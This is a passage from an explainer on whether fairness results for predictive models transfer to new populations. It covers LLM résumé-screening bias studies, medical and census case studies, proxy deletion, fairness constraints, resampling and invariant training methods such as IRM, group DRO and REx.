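Further changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (That test used an older Claude model instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.) The largest gaps were about 12 points, and they always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page were responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those phrases.

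The researchers also tested a proxy for race by replacing the name on the résumé with membership of a college's alumni network. Models in the Meta setting favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over members from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also suggest prestige or region, so the researchers looked for signs that the models were responding to race. They ran the models on artificial scenarios about Black and White people, recorded the internal activations, and took the difference between the average activations for each group as a "race direction". They then shifted the activations along this direction to the midpoint between the groups while the model read a résumé. This edit greatly reduced the college gap even though the scenarios had nothing to do with colleges, which suggests that the models had been treating the college as a sign of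 race. Across all tests, the same edit combined with one for sex kept gaps below 2.5 points.

In these experiments, the model's use of a cue changed, but neither of the proxy's two links did, because the résumés were the same throughout. This still matters to employers, because moving a prompt-based screen to another company usually means changing the company description. A fairness metric could then change even if the two companies had identical applicants. Nobody in the experiments went on to do the job, so we can't tell from the results whether the company description made the decisions more or less accurate.

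Replacing the model can have a similar effect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with one fixed prompt on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and, in a parallel test, male names by 1.92 points. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Most leaned towards Black and female names, by up to 3.01 and 5.80 points respectively. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex. An employer that upgraded its model could therefore have seen the gap reverse and later disappear while the applicants and the prompt stayed the same. But the prompt described each job only by firm, title, location and date, with no text about the company's culture, which makes it closer to the short prompts of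 Karvonen and Marks than to their realistic ones. Newer models may still show gaps when given more context.

A study in Japan that included a newer Claude model still found a gap. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate them from 1 to 10 under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated almost all of the gap. A gap of this size affects only applicants close to the threshold, so its effect on selection rates would depend on how many of them there are.

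Other recent studies find gaps in the opposite direction, or none:

- Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The male versions received estimates that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher. Some of the gap came from the name, title and pronouns, and the rest from descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.
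- *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. Language skills gave away ethnicity and hobbies gave away sex. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women, though results varied a great deal between models.
- Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste in the four models they tested.

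These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies used different models, cues and prompts, and asked for different outputs. Each result applies to one configuration. Keita and colleagues point out that a model can look biased on one output and not on another, even for the same candidate. None of the studies measured job performance, so they are evidence only about fairness metrics.

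### Skin conditions and intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues come closer to showing why a fairness result fails to carry over to another population, because they had a recorded outcome for every patient they tested. They trained a model on 12,024 American cases to identify skin conditions from photographs, age and sex. They counted a prediction as correct if the recorded condition was among the model's three most likely answers. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs for new cases from the US service, from Colombia, and from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

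| Age | United States (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US, 12.86 in Colombia, and more than 21 in Australia and New Zealand. Someone who checked the model only on American patients could reasonably have called it fair with respect to age.

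Other gaps hardly changed. The difference between men and women was about one point in both the US and Colombia, and the largest difference between groups of skin types was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia. The group with the darkest skin types had only 53 patients in the American test data. So with the same model and the same patients, a fairness result can carry over to a new population for one protected attribute and fail badly for another.

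The shift from the US to Colombia changed diagnoses and photographs as well as age. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency between the US and Colombia, and 25 differed between the US and Australia and New Zealand. Age is an input to the model, so the same input value predicted different conditions in different populations. The number of photographs per case also differed. For women over 65 with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median was three in the US and five in Colombia.

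This is evidence that the relation between features and outcome changed along with the fairness metric. The model receives age and sex directly, so this isn't a pure case of a proxy. Schrouff and colleagues didn't measure how much of the age gap each change caused, but differences in how common the conditions are can't fully explain it, because gaps also grew within single conditions. For seborrhoeic keratosis, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 4 points in the US and almost 32 in Australia and New Zealand, though some of these groups contained few patients.

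Their second case came from one American hospital system. A model used data from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general intensive care units, and the target was 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the pattern across ages was different. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was 78.8% in the general units, 5 points below the youngest group, and 83.2% in the cardiac units, slightly above that group. The gap between men and women also increased, from about 1 point to 2.7.

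Patients in the cardiac units differed in age, sex, previous illnesses and treatment. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found no significant change in how often patients stayed longer than three days. This is weak evidence that similar patients had the same chance of a long stay in both kinds of unit. Treatments differed so much that a classifier could tell which kind of unit a patient was in 87% of the time, so there were few comparable patients and the test could easily have missed a real change. The fairness metric and the patients' features both changed, but it remains unclear whether the relation between those features and long stays changed too.

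### Two remedies that failed to transfer

In the intensive-care case, Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's finished predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. On the general units, the equalized odds gap fell nearly to zero and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. On the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 11.4. The adjustment suited the age pattern of the general units, which the cardiac units didn't share. A similar adjustment for demographic parity removed the parity gap on the general units, but on the cardiac units the gap went from 0.066 to 0.078, a change smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

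Training the skin model on more varied data did not narrow its age gap in Colombia. Adding the Australian and New Zealand cases to the American ones roughly doubled the training set, and overall accuracy in Colombia came closer to accuracy at the source. But when only the model's first answer counted, the largest gap between age groups there was 11.5 points before the change and 11.4 after it, compared with 4.3 points on test data from the combined source. The added clinics saw many more cancers than the Colombian service did, so the combined data differed from the target in new ways.

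### Differences between US states and years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used the American Community Survey to build prediction tasks for all fifty states and Puerto Rico, for each year from 2014 to 2018. In their main experiments, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured demographic parity as the difference between the shares of White and Black people whom the model predicts to earn more than that.

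When a model trained in one state was tested in another, its accuracy and parity gap could each rise or fall. Models with thresholds adjusted to produce parity in the training state could lose it elsewhere. Adjusting the thresholds also reduced accuracy by different amounts, from less than 1 percentage point in some states to almost 5 in others. Another method, which transforms the data before training, narrowed the parity gap by 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others.

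Using one set of thresholds for the whole country reduced the national parity gap from 17.7 points to 0.3, with an accuracy of 79.2%. Individual states could still have larger gaps, because, as with the pooled pymetrics figures, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. When Ding and colleagues instead trained and adjusted a separate model in each state, the national gap was about as small and accuracy rose to 80.2%.

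As in the career-break example, a change in the parity gap shows that Black people, White people or both have different features in another state, such as different occupations or levels of education. It does not show whether those features predict income differently there, even though the survey records everyone's income. Changes in accuracy could come from differences in the features or in how they relate to income, and Ding and colleagues did not separate the two.

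Ding and colleagues found a different pattern over time when they trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, while the parity gap stayed essentially constant, both for ordinary models and for those adjusted to achieve parity. This may be because pay rose while the income threshold stayed at $50,000, so people with the same features became more likely to exceed it. Such a change would reduce accuracy without affecting selection rates, as in the first career-break target. Ding and colleagues do not identify the cause, and the tests span only four years.

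Over a longer period, a fixed income threshold can change the prediction task substantially. In 1994, the year covered by the older Adult dataset, about 24% of people had individual incomes above $50,000. In the 2018 data, about 37% did. For models trained separately on each dataset, the gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was 11.5 points in 1994 and 14.8 in 2018. The later gap is larger, but the two models were predicting who belonged to quite different parts of the income distribution.

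Later work on such data distinguishes the two kinds of shift. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023) introduced the WhyShift benchmark and found that changes in the outcome for given features were the most common of the natural shifts they studied in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extended the comparison to 7,650 shifts from one place to another, using the survey's data on income, changes of address and public health insurance. Both papers are mainly about predictive performance, so they don't establish how often such a shift opens a fairness gap. But they give a reason to doubt corrections that use only the target's features, such as reweighting the source data to match them, because these corrections assume that the outcome for given features stays the same. When it changes, the source data may reveal little about the target, and an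 employer would need outcomes from the new population to learn what a career break or a postcode predicts there.

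## Does removing the proxy or balancing groups in training solve the problem?

An employer that doesn't trust a proxy can delete the feature, or keep it and require the training algorithm to treat groups equally on the source data. Neither remedy needs data from the target population, so an employer can use either one before it sees its new applicants.

### Deleting the proxy

Suppose the employer in the career-break example deletes the break from its records and retrains its screen. The algorithm now predicts from the remaining features, written W, and what it learns is

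P(Y = 1 | W) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | W, Z = z) · P(Z = z | W).

The deleted feature Z still appears in this formula. The last factor describes how well the remaining features predict Z, and if they predict it perfectly, deleting Z changes nothing. For instance, if a CV lists the graduation year and total years of employment, subtracting the years employed from the years since graduation gives the length of any break.

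Weaker clues to a break also matter. Suppose 80% of applicants with a break and 10% of those without one use a CV that lists skills instead of dates. Suppose also that this choice has no other connection with sex or performance. At the source, 38% of people with such a CV would do well in the job, against 58% of everyone else. A screen that passes anyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well would therefore reject CVs without dates. The table compares this screen with the original one, and with a case where no remaining feature is informative and the employer passes everyone. The target is the site where breaks no longer predict performance.

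| | Original screen | Break deleted, CV layout remains | No informative feature remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the source | 62.5% | 59% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy at the target | 55% | 54.5% | 60% |
| Impact ratio at both sites | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap in true positive rates at the target | 30 points | 21 points | 0 |

Deleting the proxy while the layout is still available lowers accuracy at the source by 3.5 points and leaves most of the gap at the target. Removing the proxy completely lowers accuracy by 10 points at the source but raises it by 5 at the target, so whether it is worthwhile depends on where the employer uses the screen.

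Removing a feature can even make a stable relation unstable. At the other target, where men have breaks as often as women, a break predicts performance exactly as it did at the source. But more of the CVs without dates come from people with breaks than at the source, so the share of candidates with such CVs who would do well falls from 38% to 35%.

Free text contains many such clues, as Parasurama and Sedoc found in résumés. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They converted résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. A simple model could tell men's applications from women's almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns, titles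 and other explicit signs of sex with neutral wording and recomputed the embeddings, the AUROC was still 0.813.

Deletion is harmless when Z says nothing about the outcome that W doesn't already say:

Y ⊥ Z | W.

Removing the proxy solves the problem only if the proxy adds no predictive information beyond the other features, at the target as well as at the source. If this holds at the source, a well-trained model with plenty of data would give the proxy no weight, and removing it mainly protects against chance patterns in small samples. An employer can check the condition at the source by training with and without the proxy. To check it at the target, the employer needs outcome data from the target, or at least evidence from several other environments, which invariant training methods use.

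### Removing all information about the group

Fair representation learning, which Parikh and colleagues used to achieve demographic parity, is a more thorough form of deletion because it removes group information from a model's internal representation of each person. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged such methods by three inconsistent standards. Some check only whether rates are equal across groups, even if accuracy falls. Others seek the best accuracy in each group on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Still others train on biased data and test on data without the bias. The methods were designed for the first purpose, but researchers have often used them for the other two, with mixed results.

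The paper proves that under the second standard such methods can't succeed. Let W be the features that reflect the outcome Y and Z those that reflect group membership. In a skin image, W might be the lesion and Z the surrounding skin tone. A fair representation is "effective" if it removes group information that ordinary training would have used. Ordinary training uses Z only if Z helps predict Y once W is known, so the source data must violate Y ⊥ Z | W. A fair representation is "harmless" if it keeps everything that helps predict Y in the target data. Since a fair representation can depend only on W, the target data must satisfy Y ⊥ Z | W. Both conditions can hold only if the source and target data differ.

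The proof assumes an ideal model with unlimited data, but experimental results were consistent with it. Jones and colleagues tested eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using five medical imaging datasets. When training and test data had the same distribution, removing group information never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and sometimes reduced it greatly.

They then added one of three biases to the training data and tested on unaltered data. The first made the disease look different in one group, the second changed how common it was there, and the third corrupted that group's labels. In hiring, the corresponding problems would be equally able men and women describing their work differently, unequal base rates, and recruiters who mark down one sex. Removing group information helped only with the first bias, and only when a model could easily tell the groups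 apart. When the groups were hard to distinguish, accuracy fell substantially for both. The signs of group membership were probably mixed up with the signs of disease, so removing one damaged the other.

This remedy can therefore improve accuracy only if the source and target differ, but a difference doesn't guarantee improvement. The researchers also created the biases themselves. They point out that anyone with a real unbiased dataset to test on could train on it instead.

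### A fairness constraint fits one population

The second remedy leaves the inputs unchanged. The developer minimises error while keeping a fairness gap, such as the difference in selection rates between groups, below a chosen limit, and calculates both the error and the gap only from the source data.

Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women in the source population would do well, the groups are equally large, and a test identifies these people without error. If the system is constrained to select 50% of each group so that selection rates are equal, it must reject one in six of the suitable men and pass one in six of the unsuitable women, which lowers its accuracy to 90%. In the target population, half of each group would do well, but the same system selects 42% of men and 58% of women, an impact ratio of 0.71. Without the constraint, the test would have selected 50% of each group there with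 perfect accuracy, so the constraint caused the disparity.

Roh and colleagues predict this kind of failure from the correlation between outcome and group, their measure of dependence shift. For two groups and two outcomes, it is

ρ = [P(Y=1, A=1) · P(Y=0, A=0) − P(Y=1, A=0) · P(Y=0, A=1)] / √[P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) · P(A=1) · P(A=0)].

In the example, ρ is 0.2 at the source and 0 at the target. For fixed group sizes and a fixed overall success rate, Roh and colleagues show that a higher correlation means a worse trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. The reason is easy to see with two equally large groups. In each group, the share of wrong decisions is at least the difference between its selection rate s and its base rate π. Under parity both groups have the same s, so

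error ≥ ½ |s − π₁| + ½ |s − π₀| ≥ ½ |π₁ − π₀|.

A 20-point difference in base rates therefore makes at least 10% of decisions wrong, no matter how good the features are. A system trained under that limit keeps making these errors in a target population where they are no longer necessary.

Equalized odds has no such limit, because a perfect predictor satisfies it at any correlation. Real predictors are imperfect, though, and on synthetic data the researchers found that a higher correlation worsened this trade-off too. They also give a limit for systems that aim at both metrics. If the gaps in selection rates and in error rates are all at most ε, then

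|π₁ − π₀| · |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε.

If the groups' base rates differ by 20 percentage points and the true positive rate is 60 points higher than the false positive rate, at least one of the gaps must be 6 points or more.

### Resampling before training

Roh and colleagues propose changing the source data before applying a fairness constraint. The developer first collects the outcome and group, but not the features, of some people in the target population, and uses them to estimate the difference in base rates between groups. Estimating this difference to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 880 people per group. An optimisation program then finds proportions for the four combinations of outcome and group that match the estimated difference while staying as close as possible to the original proportions. The developer resamples the source data to these proportions and runs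 any fair training method on the result.

The most realistic test used American income data from the 1990s for training and from the 2010s for testing. The researchers took the outcomes and groups of 1,000 people from the newer data. They measured disparity as the largest difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate. FairBatch, a method that adjusts how often each group appears during training, had a disparity of 0.128 and an accuracy of 64.3%. After resampling, its disparity was 0.068 and its accuracy 69.4%, close to the 0.044 and 70.4% it achieved when trained on the newer data. The gain was smaller on COMPAS, where the researchers set the correlation at the target to half that at the source. Disparity fell from 0.038 to 0.027, and accuracy hardly changed.

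Resampling relies on a reasonable estimate of the target correlation. In a synthetic test where the true target correlation was 60% of the source's, resampling no longer improved fairness when the researchers gave the program an estimate of 30% or less. Employers also face the old problem of not knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't fix the career-break screen. Resampling changes how many good and poor performers of each sex are in the data, but breaks stay as common within each of these four groups as they were in the source data. If the employer resampled its source data to match the first target, where 60% of each sex would do well, people with a break would appear to have a 39% chance of doing well, when their true chance there is 60%. A model trained on the resampled data would still reject them.

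### When the source data misrepresent the target

A fairness constraint can also improve accuracy in the target population. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) considers a source population in which some groups are underrepresented but the model's average error within each group is the same as in the target. Ordinary training gives too little weight to the underrepresented groups, and a constraint may make up for this.

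Take risk parity, which requires the same average error in each group. Let R₁ and R₀ be the error rates of an ordinary model for the majority and the minority, with R₀ the larger, and let c be the common error rate of the constrained model. If the majority makes up a share p of the target, the constrained model has the lower overall error when

p < (R₀ − c) / (R₀ − R₁).

For example, suppose the ordinary model misjudges 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the constrained model misjudges 18% of each. The two models then have the same overall error rate when the majority's share of the population is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. The ordinary model makes fewer errors in a population that is 90% majority (12% against 18%), but the constrained model makes fewer when the groups are the same size (18% against 20%).

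Maity and colleagues prove a stronger result for constraints that compare errors separately for good and poor outcomes, such as equalized odds. A model trained on the source under such a constraint can match the best possible model for the target, however much the mix of groups within each outcome differs between the two populations. This requires that the overall share of good outcomes is the same in both populations, that a model's error rate within each combination of group and outcome is also the same in both, and that the best model for the target satisfies the constraint.

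One experiment used COMPAS data with four groups defined by race and sex. In the test data, the groups were resized to be equally large, while the overall share of reoffenders stayed the same. On this data, a model trained for equalized odds on the original mix was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a model with a loose constraint. On test data with the original mix, the equalized-odds model was less accurate than the loosely constrained one, at 66.0% compared with 66.8%.

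This supports using fairness constraints at a firm whose old records cover few women but describe them accurately. It doesn't extend to proxy shift, where errors within groups change. The career-break screen makes more errors among women at the first target than at the source, so the assumption fails there.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, accept that fairness constraints can appear to help, but they attribute part of the effect to an unsuitable comparison. If the source data has the wrong mix of groups, ordinary training optimizes for the wrong population. A constraint that happens to give the underrepresented group more weight then appears to leave performance unchanged or even improve it. For the same reason, comparison with an uncorrected model can misstate how much performance is lost by imposing fairness. Asiaee and Aryan recommend correcting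 the mix first and measuring the loss against the corrected model.

The obvious correction is to weight each group by its share of the target. With few people in the smaller group, however, this gives great influence to a handful of records. Asiaee and Aryan show that a compromise has the lowest bound on error:

weight = (1 − γ) · target share + γ · source share,

where γ is larger when the smaller group has few records or when the groups need similar models. In a simulation with a minority of 10% at the source and 50% at the target, the best weight was about 30%.

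On the Adult census data, with women making up 5% of 1,000 training records and half of the target, a model constrained to demographic parity reached 76.2% accuracy and an ordinary one 74.8%. The corrected model reached 77.5%, so parity lowered accuracy by 1.3 points relative to that model instead of raising it by 1.4. The 74.8% is puzzling, because elsewhere in the paper an ordinary model trained on the same number of records, only 1% of them from women, reached 82.3%. The main experiment, with 10% women, is a better guide. The correction raised accuracy only from 82.8% to 83.1%, and adding the parity constraint lowered it to 78.5%. Most of the loss of accuracy from parity on these data was therefore real. The paper, like the work of Maity and colleagues, assumes that only the mix of groups changes.

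### Choosing inputs that the decision justifies

A developer can also use only features that experts consider relevant. Isley and colleagues did this with their master's applications. They worked with admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 items, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of recommendations. A language model then extracted these items from each application. Sex was much harder to predict from the resulting numbers, with an AUROC of 0.617.

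To test the effect of biased past decisions, the researchers treated the admissions officers' real scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They made biased copies by adding a random amount to each man's score and subtracting a random amount from each woman's. The average amount, b, ranged from 0 to 2.5 points. They trained models on the biased scores and looked at the 20% of applicants each model ranked highest.

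With ordinary embeddings, the share of women among those selected fell to almost zero at the largest bias. The researchers derived why. If the bias depends only on sex, then rewriting an application to look male instead of female changes its predicted score by

baseline difference + 2b · (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is male).

The last term was 0.91 for the embeddings, so nearly all of the bias passed into the predictions. The rubric models showed almost no such difference at any level of b. They also selected the most balanced classes, and those with the highest true scores, of the methods compared. Removing all correlation between the embeddings and sex worked less well, and it pushes selection towards equal rates even if one group is better qualified.

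At baseline, when trained on the true scores, the embedding model still rated male versions about 0.6 points lower, with a wide margin of error. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant information that correlates with sex, so the model used signs of sex in its place. Deleting a job-related feature could have the same effect, because the model may use other inputs as stand-ins for what that feature measured. They offer this as another possible explanation for why Amazon's screening tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

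Removing features can also improve accuracy when the labels are biased. A model with both the embeddings and the rubric predicted the biased scores better than a model with the rubric alone, but it predicted the true scores worse because it had also learned the bias. An employer that compares models by how well they reproduce past decisions would choose the model that predicts true scores less accurately.

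The researchers based the rubric on the scoring guide behind the "true" scores, which favoured it in the test. But rubric models also did better in a separate check that used students' first-year grades in quantitative courses. They did worse when the bias was tied to a rubric item. In one simulation, the researchers rewarded applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Rewriting applications to look male or female still made almost no difference. Yet as the reward grew, the true scores of the class the rubric model selected fell, eventually below those of the class the embedding model selected.

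The study shows how relevant inputs limit the effect of biased labels, but all of these applications came from one programme, so it doesn't test a move to a new population. An employer could reasonably include years of continuous experience in its rubric. If continuity is irrelevant to the work at the next site, a model that rewards it would be wrong there and would still disadvantage people with career breaks.

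## How do invariant training methods work?

An employer with records from only one site can't tell whether a career break will predict performance elsewhere, however carefully it chooses or balances those records. With records from several sites, it can compare how career breaks relate to performance at each one, and invariant training methods make this comparison part of training. They assume that if a feature's relation to the outcome varies between known environments, a system should not rely on that feature in a new one.

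Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The background helps identify the animal in both countries, but its reliability varies, while a cow's shape is the same everywhere. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the photographs and minimises the average error. Pooling discards the information about which country each photograph came from, so ERM uses the background as readily as the shape.

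In the career-break example, 30% of people with a break do well at the source and 60% at the first target. If the employer had outcomes from both sites before building the screen, an invariant method would discard the break. If the employer compared the source with the second target instead, the method would keep the break, because those sites differ only in the share of men with a break. The impact ratio still changes between those two sites, so an invariant relation to the outcome doesn't guarantee stable fairness metrics.

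### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a model into two parts. A representation Φ converts a person's features into the information the model will use, and a classifier w turns that information into a score. Write Rᵉ for the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

on the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower error than w.

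The sum rewards accuracy, as in ERM. The condition concerns what would happen if an analyst kept the representation and trained a new classifier on one environment alone. The new classifier should do no better there than the shared one. For squared error and the usual error measure in classification, the best classifier returns the average outcome for each value of the representation. The condition therefore means that

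E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment e] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment e′]

for any two training environments and every value h that occurs in both. In hiring, applicants with the same representation must do equally well on average at each employer. A model that meets this condition is an invariant predictor.

### IRMv1 and its gradient penalty

The condition is hard to impose directly, because every candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty in a practical version called IRMv1:

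minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ now produces the score itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. w can be fixed at 1 because Φ can be rescaled to make up for any other value. Rᵉ(Φ) is the ordinary error, and λ determines how much training accuracy the method trades for invariance. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

The gradient is the slope of the error as w moves away from 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the error there is at its lowest point and the slope is zero. Any other slope means that an analyst could reduce the error in that environment by stretching or shrinking all the scores, so the shared classifier is not optimal there. For squared error, the slope is

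2 (E[Φ²] − E[YΦ]) = 2 E[Φ²] · (1 − wₑ), where wₑ = E[YΦ] / E[Φ²]

is the best multiplier for environment e. The penalty is zero only if wₑ = 1 everywhere, which means that all training environments share the same best multiplier.

Arjovsky and colleagues show why a seemingly simpler method, penalising the distance between the shared classifier and the best one in each environment, works badly. As the representation shrinks an unstable feature's contribution, the best classifier compensates by giving that feature a larger weight. The distance therefore grows as the feature fades, and drops to zero only when the feature is gone. The gradient penalty instead falls smoothly as the feature fades.

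However, the gradient penalty is a weaker test than the original condition. Suppose half of applicants score 0.3 and half score 0.6. At one employer, 30% of the lower-scoring group and 60% of the higher-scoring group do well, while at another the rates are 40% and 55%. The slope at the second employer is proportional to 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0, so IRMv1 does not detect that the same score means different things at the two employers. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) also notes that IRMv1 misses some of the required invariances.

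A large neural network can also make the penalty ineffective by reproducing every training outcome. It then has no error left to reduce in any environment, so all the slopes are zero, whichever features it uses. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the penalty to the weights of the training records instead of to the network. The software trains a network on weighted records in the ordinary way, measures the IRMv1 penalty, adjusts the weights to lower it, and repeats. Each record has only one weight, which leaves much less to adjust and so less room for overfitting. For example, the paper mentions a dataset of 200,000 photographs and a common network with 11.4 million parameters.

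### What invariance costs and gains

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the method with a small linear model, which also fits a hiring decision:

X₁ = skill, with variance s

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let X₁ be the result of a work sample that measures skill exactly, Y job performance, and X₂ previous salary. Salary depends on performance because past employers paid better workers more. All three variables are measured as deviations from their averages, and s differs between employers.

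A regression of performance on both features gives the work sample a weight of 1 / (s + 1) and salary a weight of s / (s + 1). Salary therefore gets more weight as s rises and the link between skill and performance becomes noisier. The work sample and salary each have a weight of 0.5 when s = 1, but their weights are 0.2 and 0.8 when s = 4. The invariant rule uses only the work sample, which then has a weight of 1 in both environments.

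At s = 1, the two-feature rule has a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the work sample alone, so giving up salary doubles the error. Now suppose that at a new employer the relation between salary and performance reverses, so that X₂ = −Y + noise. This could happen if the best applicants there came from a poorly paid public sector. The error of the two-feature rule becomes

X₁ + 1.5 × (noise in performance) − 0.5 × (noise in salary),

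with a mean square of 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The work sample alone still has an error of 1.0. Predicting average performance for everyone would have an error of 2.0, so the two-feature rule is worse than having no information at all.

Whether to drop salary depends on how likely such a reversal is. If its probability is q, the expected error of the two-feature rule is 0.5 + 3q, which exceeds 1.0 when q is above one in six. A weaker link may not justify dropping salary. If X₂ = bY + noise and b falls from 1, the two-feature rule remains better until b reaches about 0.38. If only s changes, from 1 to 4, the two-feature rule learned at s = 1 has an error of 1.25, compared with 4.0 for the work sample alone. A relation that varies between environments can therefore be useful in all of them, but IRM still discards it.

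The example also shows how the penalty affects the choice of rule. If a developer pools equal amounts of data from s = 1 and s = 4, ERM gives weights of 0.29 and 0.71. The slope of the error is then +0.61 in the first environment, where the scores are too spread out, and −0.61 in the second, where they are too close together. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM does not adjust the weights further. IRMv1 adds the squares of the slopes, which gives a penalty of 0.75. The ERM rule has a total error of 1.43 across the two environments, while the work sample alone has a total error of 5 and no penalty. The ERM rule therefore has the lower objective when λ = 1, at 2.18 against 5, but raising λ to 10 increases its objective to 8.93, above the work sample's 5.

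### Minimising the worst error or equalising errors

Two other methods use the same kind of data but have different aims. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks, minimises the error in whichever group or environment has the largest:

minimise maxₑ Rᵉ.

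Training to minimize the worst group's loss protects against a shift to any mixture of the training populations. The developer must know each training record's group, but the finished model doesn't need it. As with IRMv1, the method has no effect when a network fits its training data perfectly, so Sagawa and colleagues had to limit how closely the network could fit.

Group DRO does not look for stable relations. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, its solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for ordinary training with different weights on the environments. In the linear example, every rule's error is at least as large at s = 4 as at s = 1, so group DRO yields the best rule for s = 4, which relies on salary even more than the ERM rule does.

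Risk extrapolation (REx), by Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, prepares for differences larger than those in the training data. If two employers differ in some direction, a third may differ in the same direction by more. A model whose error is the same at the first two should be less sensitive to such a change, so the simplest version of REx penalises the variance of the errors:

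minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ).

IRM requires the best classifier to be the same in every environment, whereas REx requires the error to be the same. REx can help under covariate shift, where only the mix of features changes. IRM doesn't help then, because the full set of features is already invariant. But REx does badly if the outcome is inherently harder to predict in some environments, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. This happens in the linear example, because the noise in performance grows with s. The only linear rule with equal errors in both environments uses salary alone.

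| Method, trained on s = 1 and s = 4 | Weights on work sample / salary | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = 4 | Error at s = 1 if the salary link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 5.49 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 6.44 |
| REx with a very large β | 0 / 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| IRM with a very large λ | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Of the four methods, only IRM withstands the reversal, but its error at s = 4 is about five times that of ERM.

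If the environments are groups such as men and women, group DRO reduces the model's error on the group with the highest error. REx pushes the groups towards equal average error. This is called risk parity, and Maity and colleagues studied it as a fairness constraint.

### Groups as environments

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest applying IRM to fairness in the same way, with groups as environments. For a score S, the invariance condition becomes

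P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s.

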